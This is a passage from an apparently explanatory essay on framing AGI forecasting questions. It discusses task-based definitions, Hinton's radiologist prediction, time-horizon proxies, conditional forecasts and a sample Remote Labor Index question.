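People with different ideas of AGI would settle a robust forecast question in the same way. Fixing the tasks, the standard and the year is a good start. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that did this. Its definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019, with the tasks taken from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Work that machines have since made cheap would stay on the list, and failure on a single task could not delay the result for decades. But the definition allows many separate machines to share the work, so it covers Kilov's archipelago of specialists as well as a single general system. Testing thousands of tasks would also take too long, so in practice someone would have to choose a sample.

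A forecasting question also has to make clear whether it is about what AI can do or what people do with it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of radiologists grew, by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023 according to one of its sources. That growth is good evidence that hospitals didn't replace radiologists, but it doesn't show whether software read scans better than they did in 2021, which was the other half of Hinton's claim. Separate questions about accuracy and employment would have avoided this problem.

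When forecasters replace a vague milestone with something researchers already measure, the link between the two may be just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project used to forecast its Automated Coder milestone from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before models fail too often. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call relying on time horizons a serious weakness, because nobody knows what time horizon a system would need to replace a company's engineers, or whether any would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers' work, which is closer to the milestone but harder to measure.

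A forecasting question should also state its conditions. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown can't be compared with one that includes the chance of a treaty, a war or a chip shortage. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and asks whether they can do as well on conditional ones. If they can, it will become easy to get forecasts for the same milestone with and without a slowdown. Alexander also complains that the wording of resolution criteria on forecasting sites keeps misleading people, a problem that faster forecasting won't solve.

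A question about the Remote Labor Index could avoid most of these problems: "By December 31, 2028, will the index's organisers have published a score of at least 80% for a single AI system on the original set of projects?" It specifies the tasks, the pass mark, the deadline and who decides the result. The organisers are also likely to run the test anyway, which isn't true of the *Montezuma's Revenge* test. The question still needs a rule for what happens if the organisers stop publishing or if the projects leak into training data. Legg, Hassabis and a sceptic who thinks AGI is a meaningless term could all answer it. If they also estimated the chance that a system with that score would meet their own definition of AGI, the two answers would show how much of their disagreement was about the word.
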